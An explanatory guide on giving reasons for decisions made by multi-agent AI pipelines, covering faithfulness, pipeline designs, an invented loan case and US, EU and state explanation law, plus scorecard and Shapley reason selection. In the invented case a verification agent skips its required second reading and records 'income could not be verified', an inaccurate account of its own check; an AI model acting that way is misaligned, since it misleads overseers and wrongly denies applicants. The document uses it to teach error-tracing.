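# Giving people reasons for decisions made by several AI agents together

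## What it means to give reasons for a decision several agents made

Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies have long used software to help decide who gets a loan, a payout, a job or a benefit. For most of that time the software was a set of written rules or a single statistical model, and explaining a decision meant explaining those rules or that model. Some organisations now divide the work among several AI programs, which read documents, check facts, score the application and pass their results to one another. People turned down by such a system usually want to know why, and in many cases the law entitles them to an answer. Whoever writes that answer has to describe accurately how the decision was made, in a way the person can use.

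### Agents, pipelines and intermediate outputs

Here, an agent is a software component, usually built on a language model, that takes in information, chooses an action and passes on a result. The word is older than language models. In its 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, gives automatic stock ordering as an example of the older kind. Developers now connect language models to databases, memory and other software, so that one agent can handle a scanned letter or a loosely worded instruction. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the language model, which supplies the reasoning, from the agent, which is the larger system that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act.

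A pipeline is the whole arrangement of agents, models and rules that turns an application into a decision. An intermediate output is anything one part passes to another, such as a figure, a score, a flag or a message. Applicants know what they submitted and what came back, but they rarely see the intermediate outputs.

The insurer Allianz runs a pipeline of this kind in Australia for very small claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes seven agents. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary for a human employee, who makes the payment decision. All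 of this takes less than five minutes. Allianz's 2026 update, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. A person therefore makes the decision, but does so with one agent's summary of the others' work. If the fraud agent raised a flag by mistake and the handler refused the claim without reopening the file, the handler's honest reason for refusing would be that flag.

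Lenders are moving in the same direction. TD Bank put its first agent to work on mortgage applications in January 2026, and it finishes in minutes a job that normally takes a person 15 hours, according to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. Researchers have gone further and designed whole credit departments out of agents. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one layer of agents cleans the applicant's data and computes figures such as the debt-to-income ratio. A second layer assesses risks and rewards, a third weighs them against each other, and an orchestrator gives the final answer. On 200 test cases, the best version classified 60% of applicants correctly, against 45.5% for the best single agent doing all the subtasks. Neither figure is high enough for a bank to lend on, and the models date from 2024 and early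 2025. The layout is more useful than the results because it copies how credit teams already divide their work.

### Three meanings of "reason"

Philosophers have long noticed that "the reason" for an action can mean what justifies it, what motivated it, or what explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may justify it, but the ministers may have introduced it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but the belief is false and nothing justifies the killing.

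Three meanings of "reason" matter for these decisions. A reason can be a cause, something that made the decision come out as it did. It can be a ground, a fact that justifies the decision under a rule the organisation may properly apply. It can also be advice about what to change. Recourse usually means a change the person can make, or an error they can have corrected, that would alter the decision.

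Something can cause a decision without justifying it. When Jajoo and colleagues changed only the applicant's gender, from male to female, in 115 credit files, the outcome changed in 14. Some of those changes may be noise, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Where gender did change the outcome, it was a cause of the decision, but no lender could offer it as a justification.

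Philosophers disagree about whether a model can have grounds of its own. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it cannot. For Graff, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models lack these, so Graff would treat the output of explanation tools as causal explanation, and warns that talk of reasons invites users to rely on them too much. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, sees this as a problem for the law, because the moral case for a right to explanation often calls for information about reasons, which automated systems may be unable to supply. A lender can leave the philosophical question open. It can find the causes of a refusal in what the pipeline did, but the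 ground for the refusal has to come from the lender's own policy and the true facts of the application. People chose that policy and can be asked to defend it.

The idea that explanations should include advice entered the debate largely through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper gave explanations three aims: to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show what they could change to get a different result. It proposed telling people how the facts would have had to differ for the result to change. An applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody has to understand the inside of the model to produce such a statement, and the applicant can dispute the £30,000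 figure if it is wrong. However, the statement doesn't establish whether £45,000 is a defensible threshold. The paper also cautions that the smallest sufficient change may not be the most helpful one to name, because some facts are harder to change than others.

A stated reason can be correct as both cause and ground and still fail as advice. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on denials like this, where several rules may apply at once. Among 17,859 explanations that fully cited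 at least one true reason, 37% were ones where no change to the cited facts alone could have led to approval.

In some cases no useful advice exists, though the person can still receive a cause and a ground. Arunkumar V also worked through every combination of facts in simplified versions of three US benefit schemes. Among denials with several independent reasons, nobody could reverse 45% of those for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing without changing an unchangeable fact or asking for something else. These are shares of possible cases, and the shares among real applicants may be quite different.

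### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the system produced the decision. The standard definition comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A program trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. It may be worse than a vague notice, which at least prompts people to ask questions.

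Checking faithfulness is hard even for one model. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions can vary across tasks and models. One part of this is easier with agents, because a well-built pipeline keeps a trace, the stored record of one run with each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) defines one form of faithfulness as agreement between a written account and the behaviour in the trace, with human annotation as the standard of comparison. People can carry out this test, but it is less demanding, because an account can match every logged step and still leave out which step decided the outcome, or why an agent took it.

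A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation may track the decision process closely and still be too technical for the person to act on. A language model can rewrite the explanation in plain words, but the same paper warns that the rewrite can leave out causal claims or invent them.

### Chains, votes and reviewed drafts

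Someone looking for the reason behind a single model's decision has one list of inputs and one output, and can change an input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Using several agents complicates this in ways that depend on how the agents are arranged. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes three arrangements that, in the AI company's experience with dozens of development teams, cover the vast majority of uses.

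In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced. The last model may have given a low score because of a high debt ratio, but that ratio depends on an income figure that another agent read from someone's pay slip. An explanation of the last model goes back only as far as the ratio. Zhu and colleagues describe how a misperception at one step can narrow the reasoning two steps later, affect the choice of tool two steps after that and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* notes that errors in checking income can pass through later steps and surface only when a loan collapses. The ICO warns that an agent can invent a plausible fact that other agents then build on.

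In a vote, several agents judge the same case separately and a rule combines their answers. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) describes a strict version in which every model gets the same prompt and none sees another's answer. Suppose two of three agents vote to deny a loan, one because the applicant's debts are high and the other because the applicant changed jobs recently. The denial has majority support, but neither reason for it does. The result can also depend on the combining rule. Anthropic mentions taking the majority, averaging the agents' confidence or deferring to the most specialised agent, and these can give different results. If three agents put the chance of repayment at 45%, 45% and 90%, and the lender requires 50%, a majority vote denies the loan while the average, 60%, approves it. The choice of rule is then part of the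 reason for the denial, even though it does not appear in the applicant's file.

The remaining arrangement pairs an agent that drafts with an agent that reviews. The reviewer assesses the draft against set criteria, the drafter revises it, and they repeat this until the draft passes or they reach a limit on rounds. For example, the drafter recommends paying a benefit, the reviewer objects that a bank statement is missing, and the next draft recommends refusal. The reviewer never proposed refusal, and the drafter would not have proposed it without the objection. The final text may mention neither the objection nor the earlier recommendation, so an explanation based only on that text can omit the exchange that changed the result.

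Designers also nest these arrangements. Jajoo and colleagues' system, for example, assesses risk and reward in parallel in the middle of a chain. They count explainability among the benefits of dividing the work, whereas the ICO warns that many narrowly focused agents can make it much harder to understand what data a system uses and how and where it makes decisions. Both can be right, because a figure or sentence passed between two agents is easier to read than the inside of a large model, but somebody still has to establish which ones mattered. Zhu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that explanations of the parts do not combine into an explanation of the whole system, partly because they come in forms that nobody can compare, such as highlighted pixels for one component and a log of actions for another. They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment, and it applies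 most strongly to agents that plan their own work. A lending pipeline with a fixed order and a written final rule should be easier to explain.

### An invented loan case

The worked example below is an invented application. The applicant correctly states a monthly income of $4,000 and has debt payments of $1,400.

A document agent reads the applicant's papers, misses one of two pay slips and records an income of $2,800. A verification agent then compares the recorded income with the income the applicant stated. Its instructions are to order a second reading when the two differ by more than 20%. They differ by 30%, but the agent records "income could not be verified" instead of ordering a second reading. The applicant's credit score, which comes from an outside firm, passes.

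The final rule denies the loan if debt payments exceed 43% of income or if income is unverified.

| | As recorded | True |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $2,800 | $4,000 |
| Debt payments | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 50% | 35% |

The same misreading causes the application to meet both grounds for denial. The rule denies the loan, and a writing agent drafts the notice to the applicant.

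### Why the work runs backwards

A refusal is best explained by starting from the decision and working back to the application, in the reverse of the order in which the agents ran. The decision triggers the legal duty, and it is the one result the applicant is sure to know about. Working backwards also keeps the search small, whereas working forwards would mean reviewing everything every agent did, including much that had no bearing on the outcome. If Allianz turned down a claim because no storm matched it, for example, the payout agent's arithmetic would be irrelevant. The investigator asks which inputs produced a result, traces them to the agents that supplied them, and stops on reaching a fact about the applicant, a rule the organisation chose or a mistake. This method can miss a check that an agent should have made but didn't, because a missing check leaves no output to follow. The investigator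 therefore needs each agent's instructions as well as the trace.

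## Find out what the affected person is owed

What a refused applicant can demand depends on where they live, what they applied for and whose data the decision used. The oldest of these laws date from the 1970s, before decisions were divided among AI agents. Applying them to a pipeline of agents raises three questions. Does the duty to explain cover an intermediate output, such as the income of $2,800 that the document agent recorded in the invented loan case? Which firm must give the reasons when several firms run parts of the pipeline? And does the duty still apply if a person approves the result?

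### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, has also required lenders since 1976 to give reasons for an adverse action, meaning a refusal of credit or an unfavourable change to it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the decision is adverse, the notice must either give specific reasons or state the applicant's right to ask for them within 60 days. The reasons given must be the principal reasons for the adverse action. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

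The official commentary on this section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds rules that are important for pipelines. Comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". Under comment 4, a lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. Comment 3 excuses the lender from explaining how or why a factor counted, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Comment 5 lets lenders use any method to identify the principal reasons, as long as the results resemble those of either of two methods that the CFPB describes. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but considers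 more than four unlikely to help.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read these rules as imposing a legal duty of faithfulness. They also cite the purpose of the 1976 amendments. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that only works if the stated reasons are the real ones. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of their race and give their length of residence as the reason. However, the rules contain no test of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that researchers' tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

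The rules partly settle what the lender owes the applicant in the invented case. Under comment 8, a lender that refuses someone because of a factor that triggers automatic denial must disclose that specific factor. Failing either test in the final rule triggers automatic denial, so the notice has to mention the debt ratio and the unverified income. It can't mention the credit score, because comment 7 requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed, and the applicant's credit score passed. The lender also can't cite an incomplete application, because the applicant sent in both pay slips.

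None of this clearly requires the lender to disclose the $2,800 figure. The debt-to-income ratio is a factor in the rule, and under comment 3 the lender doesn't have to say how that factor counted. Lenders usually give reasons as reason codes, which are standard phrases from a fixed list. A notice with the codes "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "unable to verify income" could satisfy the letter of the regulation without giving the applicant any hint that the papers were misread. The applicant could still argue that the second phrase is inaccurate, because the verification agent skipped the second reading and the lender never really tried to verify the income.

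Regulation B's separate record-keeping rules do cover intermediate outputs. For 25 months after the notice, lenders must keep the recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, which seems to include the document agent's figure. That helps an investigator or a court, but Regulation B gives the applicant no right to see the file.

The lender must give reasons, whoever built the pipeline. When a broker or website sends an application to several lenders at once and the applicant ends up with no loan, Regulation B requires every lender that refused to give notice. A joint notice that states reasons must make clear which reasons belong to which lender. A lender may have another firm send the notice, and isn't liable for that firm's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information in time and kept reasonable procedures. That protection covers the sending of notices and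 doesn't obviously extend to a lender whose supplier misread a pay slip. The supplier might also owe reasons if its agents effectively decided, because Regulation B counts anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions as a creditor. A supplier that only reads documents probably doesn't owe reasons.

The duty to give reasons still applies when a person signs the decision, though this can change which reasons are true. If a person makes the decision, comment 6 requires the reasons to come from the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. Some lenders use a score to approve the best applicants and refuse the worst, and have a person judge those in between. If that person refuses an applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. The commentary has no example of a loan officer who reads only an agent's summary. In that case, the honest reason is the agent's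 message, as it is for the insurance handler who relies on a fraud flag.

### Credit reports and other outside information

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a report from a credit reporting agency must notify the affected person, name the agency and disclose any credit score they used, along with the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. They must also tell the person that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, and that the person has a right to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it.

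The key factors explain the score, and under the Regulation B commentary they are no substitute for the reasons for the refusal. In the invented case, the lender may not owe an FCRA notice. The US Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a decision is "based on" a report only if the report was a necessary condition for it. The applicant's score passed, so the lender would have refused whatever the report contained. The test is harder to apply when a bad report and an unverified income would each have led to refusal alone. On a strict reading, neither was necessary and the lender could skip the notice, but a cautious lender would send it.

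Another FCRA provision can cover an intermediate output. It applies when a lender refuses consumer credit partly because of information bearing on the person's creditworthiness that came from an outside source other than a reporting agency. The person can learn the nature of that information by writing to the lender within 60 days, and the lender must mention this right when it tells them of the refusal. A similar rule covers information from companies in the lender's own group.

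The applicant's right to information can depend on which company runs the agent that read the pay slips. If an outside firm's agent had read them, the applicant could probably find out that the refusal rested on an income figure from that firm, but the provision wouldn't apply if the lender's own agent had made the same mistake with the same effect. An outside firm that regularly compiles such information for lenders may even count as a reporting agency, which would bring in the fuller set of duties and the right to dispute.

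### What happened to the guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied the ECOA rules to machine learning in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. A footnote discussed tools used to explain a model's result after the model has produced it. These tools only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation, which the bureau warned may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

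The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) was aimed at lenders that tick the nearest phrase on the bureau's sample form. If a model refuses an applicant because of their profession, the CFPB thinks giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. By the same reasoning, "unable to verify income" looks doubtful when the agent had the papers and misread them.

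In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and other documents, 67 in all by the count of NCLC (2025), a US consumer law centre. The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gave three grounds. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. And it saw no good reason for anyone to have relied on documents that were generally not binding. The bureau argued that many of its past documents had gone beyond the statutes, but it didn't identify either circular as one of them. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

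The legal duty has not changed. The circulars never imposed requirements of their own, and much of their text quoted Regulation B and its commentary, which remain in force. For instance, the commentary still forbids lenders from ticking the closest reason on the form. Lenders no longer face a federal regulator publicly committed to applying these rules to AI models, but state attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce ECOA, and applicants can sue. NCLC has published advice for consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

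The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the new rule left the notice requirements alone. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, even without intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that fair-housing groups and others are challenging it in court, with written arguments running until 12 January 2027.

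The change may make accurate reasons more important. Under the amended regulation, a rejected applicant who alleges discrimination has to show intent, and the lender's stated reasons will often be the first evidence available. For small-business loans, outsiders will also have less to compare those reasons with, because the CFPB dropped the requirement that lenders report why they denied such loans in a separate rule in May 2026.

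### The European Union

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, they must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

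The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these articles in two cases about credit checks. In the first, a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court was worried that otherwise SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

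The other ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

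For the applicant whose pay slip was misread, the simpler right to see their own data may be more useful. Article 15 lets people get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. An income of $2,800 recorded against someone's name is personal data, and the applicant can ask for it without showing that it affected the decision, or even that a machine made the decision. The Court held in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person, so an agent's fraud flag or its note that income could not be verified would normally qualify too, subject to the rights of others.

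The GDPR makes the controller responsible, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that only follows the lender's instructions is a processor. It has to help the lender answer requests but does not itself owe the applicant an explanation. SCHUFA produces scores for its own business, so it is a controller with its own duties. After the ruling, an outside firm that supplies a decisive fraud score could well be in the same position. The argument is weaker for a firm that only reads an income off a pay slip, because the Court ruled on a prediction about a person's behaviour.

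Article 22 doesn't apply when a human really makes the decision. European data protection authorities have long insisted that this person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token gesture doesn't count. The SCHUFA ruling leaves even fewer cases outside the article, because an outside score counts as the decision if a clerk relies heavily on it. The Court didn't say how heavy the reliance must be, and it didn't consider a lender that runs every agent itself and has an employee approve the final recommendation. The applicant has the right to see and correct their data whether or not Article 22 applies to such a lender.

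The EU's AI Act will add a right that depends much less on who made the decision. Article 86 applies when an organisation (the "deployer") bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, determine eligibility for public benefits or price life and health insurance. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if one of the deployer's employees made the decision.

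A recorded income should count as a "main element" when, as in the invented case, both grounds for refusal depend on it, though this is open to argument. A lender might reply that the document agent performs a narrow procedural task, which can take an AI system out of the high-risk category. That would work only if the agent counts as a separate system, and it is more natural to read the whole pipeline as the system that assesses creditworthiness. Nobody will test these arguments soon, because the EU has postponed its rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 relies on those rules to determine which systems count.

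### Colorado and California

In two US states, general rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They cover more than credit, which matters because federal law gives a rejected job applicant no equivalent of the ECOA notice unless the employer used a consumer report.

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the new law's start. The new law drops the old act's impact assessments and its duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and focuses on notices and individual rights.

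Its definitions suit a pipeline well. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it covers any technology that processes personal data to produce scores, recommendations or "other information" used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The duties apply if that output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. An income figure from a document agent would qualify, and so would a score that one agent gives a job applicant's CV before another draws up the shortlist.

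After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to send a notice. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the notice must include a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role, a simple way to request more information about the technology and the data it used, and an explanation of the rights to correct data and to request human review. These requirements don't include stating the principal reasons for the decision, and someone who wants to see an intermediate output will probably have to ask for it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying these disclosures by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

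The organisation that used the technology owes the notice. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, its supplier must separately give it information, including about the technology's intended uses. This is useful background, but a description of what a document-reading agent is for won't show what it did with one applicant's pay slips. An organisation that buys agents would need a contract that gives it access to the trace.

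In Colorado, the duty still applies when a human signs the decision, because the statute covers technology that merely assists a decision. The affected person can also request a review afterwards. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. In the invented case, a reviewer who read only the agents' messages would fall short of this standard and miss the mistake, which they could have found within minutes by opening the pay slips. However, the organisation has to offer this review only as far as is commercially reasonable, so it may be able to refuse some requests.

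California's rules, issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, are further along. The state approved them in September 2025, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. On request, a business must explain the technology's logic so that the person can understand how it processed their data to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. A business would find it hard to leave out an intermediate figure that shaped the result, though the rules give trade secrets some protection. Its service providers must help it provide the explanation.

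California's rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer whose manager carefully reviews an agent's recommendation before rejecting a candidate would owe an explanation in Colorado but not in California. California's rules also won't apply to many lenders, because the state's privacy act exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy law and the FCRA already cover.

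| Regime | Does it reach the recorded income? | Who owes the explanation? | Does a human decision end the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | As a factor, but probably not as a figure | The lender | No |
| FCRA | Only if it came from outside the lender | Whoever took the adverse action | No |
| GDPR | Yes, as personal data | The controller, which may be a scoring firm | Under Article 22, if the human role is real; access to data remains |
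| AI Act, Article 86 (from December 2027) | Arguably, as a main element | The deployer | No |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Probably, on request | The organisation using the technology | No |
| California (from January 2027) | Probably, on request | The business using the technology | Yes, if the human role is real |

### Whether the rights have any content

Some scholars think that such rights deliver much less than they promise. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people a right to general information about how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, but not in the binding articles. The three also pointed out that a law limited to solely automated decisions gives organisations an incentive to add a person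 to the process and otherwise carry on as before.

In the US, a lender clearly owes reasons for each refusal, but it may give them as a few stock phrases, needn't say how any factor counted and can choose its own method for selecting the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues draw on earlier research to warn that this kind of ambiguity lets providers choose explanations that are difficult to contest. If two defensible methods give different lists of reasons for the same refusal, the lender can send the list that will provoke fewer questions.

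Enforcement is also weak. The CFPB has announced that it will limit its enforcement to what statutes require. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that an organisation generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied to the GDPR argument in the same year. They argued that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and that this amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The Court of Justice largely agreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It treated the right to information as a means of contesting automated decisions, and required an explanation of what the company actually did with the person's data. The SCHUFA ruling also made it harder, though not impossible,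 for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human sign off.

In the US, the best reply is that a duty to state true reasons affects what lenders must do before anyone reads a notice. A lender must be able to recover those reasons from its system, which gives it grounds to reject some models, keep a record of how decisions were made and find out how its suppliers' agents work. This holds even if applicants don't understand the notice, as long as there is a real chance that somebody will check whether the reasons are true. The federal regulator is stepping back, so more of that checking falls to state officials and applicants who sue.

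When a mistake happens inside a pipeline, the critics have the stronger case about reasons, but a weaker one about the law as a whole. An applicant who receives the two stock phrases may well suspect a mistake, but can't tell what income the lender recorded or how it got that figure. Under the GDPR, the same applicant could ask for their data, see that the lender recorded $2,800, and recognise that a pay slip was missing. The right to see and correct data would help this person more than the right to reasons. It would help much less if the applicant's true ratio were 50% and they wanted to know why the lender set the limit at 43%. None of these laws clearly obliges the lender to justify that choice to the applicant.

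## Choose the reasons behind a single model's score

An investigator working backwards from a refusal often finds a score first. A model turns named inputs, such as the share of a credit limit the applicant is using, into one number, which the lender compares with a pass mark. US law lets the lender choose how to find the principal reasons for the refusal. Respectable methods can give different reasons for the same applicant, even when the model never changes and nobody disputes the inputs.

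### Points on a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several characteristics and adds them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders usually set the points. They sort each characteristic into categories and calculate the ratio between how common each category is among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. The logarithm of that ratio is the category's weight of evidence, which is multiplied by a regression coefficient to give the points. Everyone in a category gets the same points, so using 85% of a credit limit counts the same for someone with fifteen years of on-time payments as for someone with a two-year record and recent arrears.

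Because the points add up to a total, a lender can find its reasons by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from an average. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In the invented scorecard below, the pass mark is 180.

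| Characteristic | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Use of credit limits | 30 | 48 | 18 | 52 | 22 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 48 | 13 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 36 | −9 | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 150 | 182 | 32 | 215 | 65 |

A lender that names two reasons will cite the use of credit limits and the age of the oldest account if it compares the applicant with people who barely passed. If it compares the applicant with everyone, it will cite payment history and the use of credit limits. Payment history moves from third place to first because, in these numbers, people who barely pass also tend to have weak payment records. Both lists are accurate, and the CFPB accepts both.

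### Dividing a gap when the effects don't add

In many newer models, the effect of one input can depend on another. Heavy use of a credit limit might matter much more for someone with a short record than for someone with a long one. Each characteristic then has no separate number of points, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the joint effect. Methods that divide a model's output for one case among its inputs are called feature attribution methods.

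The most common rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. A Shapley value is a share of a joint result, found by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo adapted the idea to refusals of credit: Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with a reference case, meaning an application that the model would approve. The participants are the factors in the application, and a factor "joins" by switching from the reference case's value to the applicant's. The share of factor k is

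φₖ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors other than k, where n is the total number of factors and s is the number in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the second bracket is what switching k to the applicant's value adds once the factors in S have switched. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. With two factors, each factor's share is the average of what it adds when it switches first and when it switches last. The shares always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score.

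In the Wells Fargo procedure, the lender first groups inputs that measure much the same thing into factors. It then picks a reference case, computes each factor's share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference case's score, and names the factors with the largest shares. Nair and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.

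They tried this on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs each, refusing anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. Their reference case was a composite with a predicted probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, which is 3.24 higher than the reference case in log-odds. The age of the applicant's first credit account contributed 1.93 of this difference, or about 60%. Most of the rest came from recent credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see someone's credit record). A notice would therefore name those two factors.

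Grouping changed the reasons for another applicant, who had several overdue accounts. With all ten inputs kept separate, two measures of overdue debt had the largest shares, 1.85 and 1.71. Credit age came third with 1.57, so a notice with two reasons would have given the same reason twice. After grouping, overdue debt had a share of 4.48 and credit age 1.79, so the notice would name both. The share of credit age rose, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed, because grouping other inputs changes the set of orders that the method averages over.

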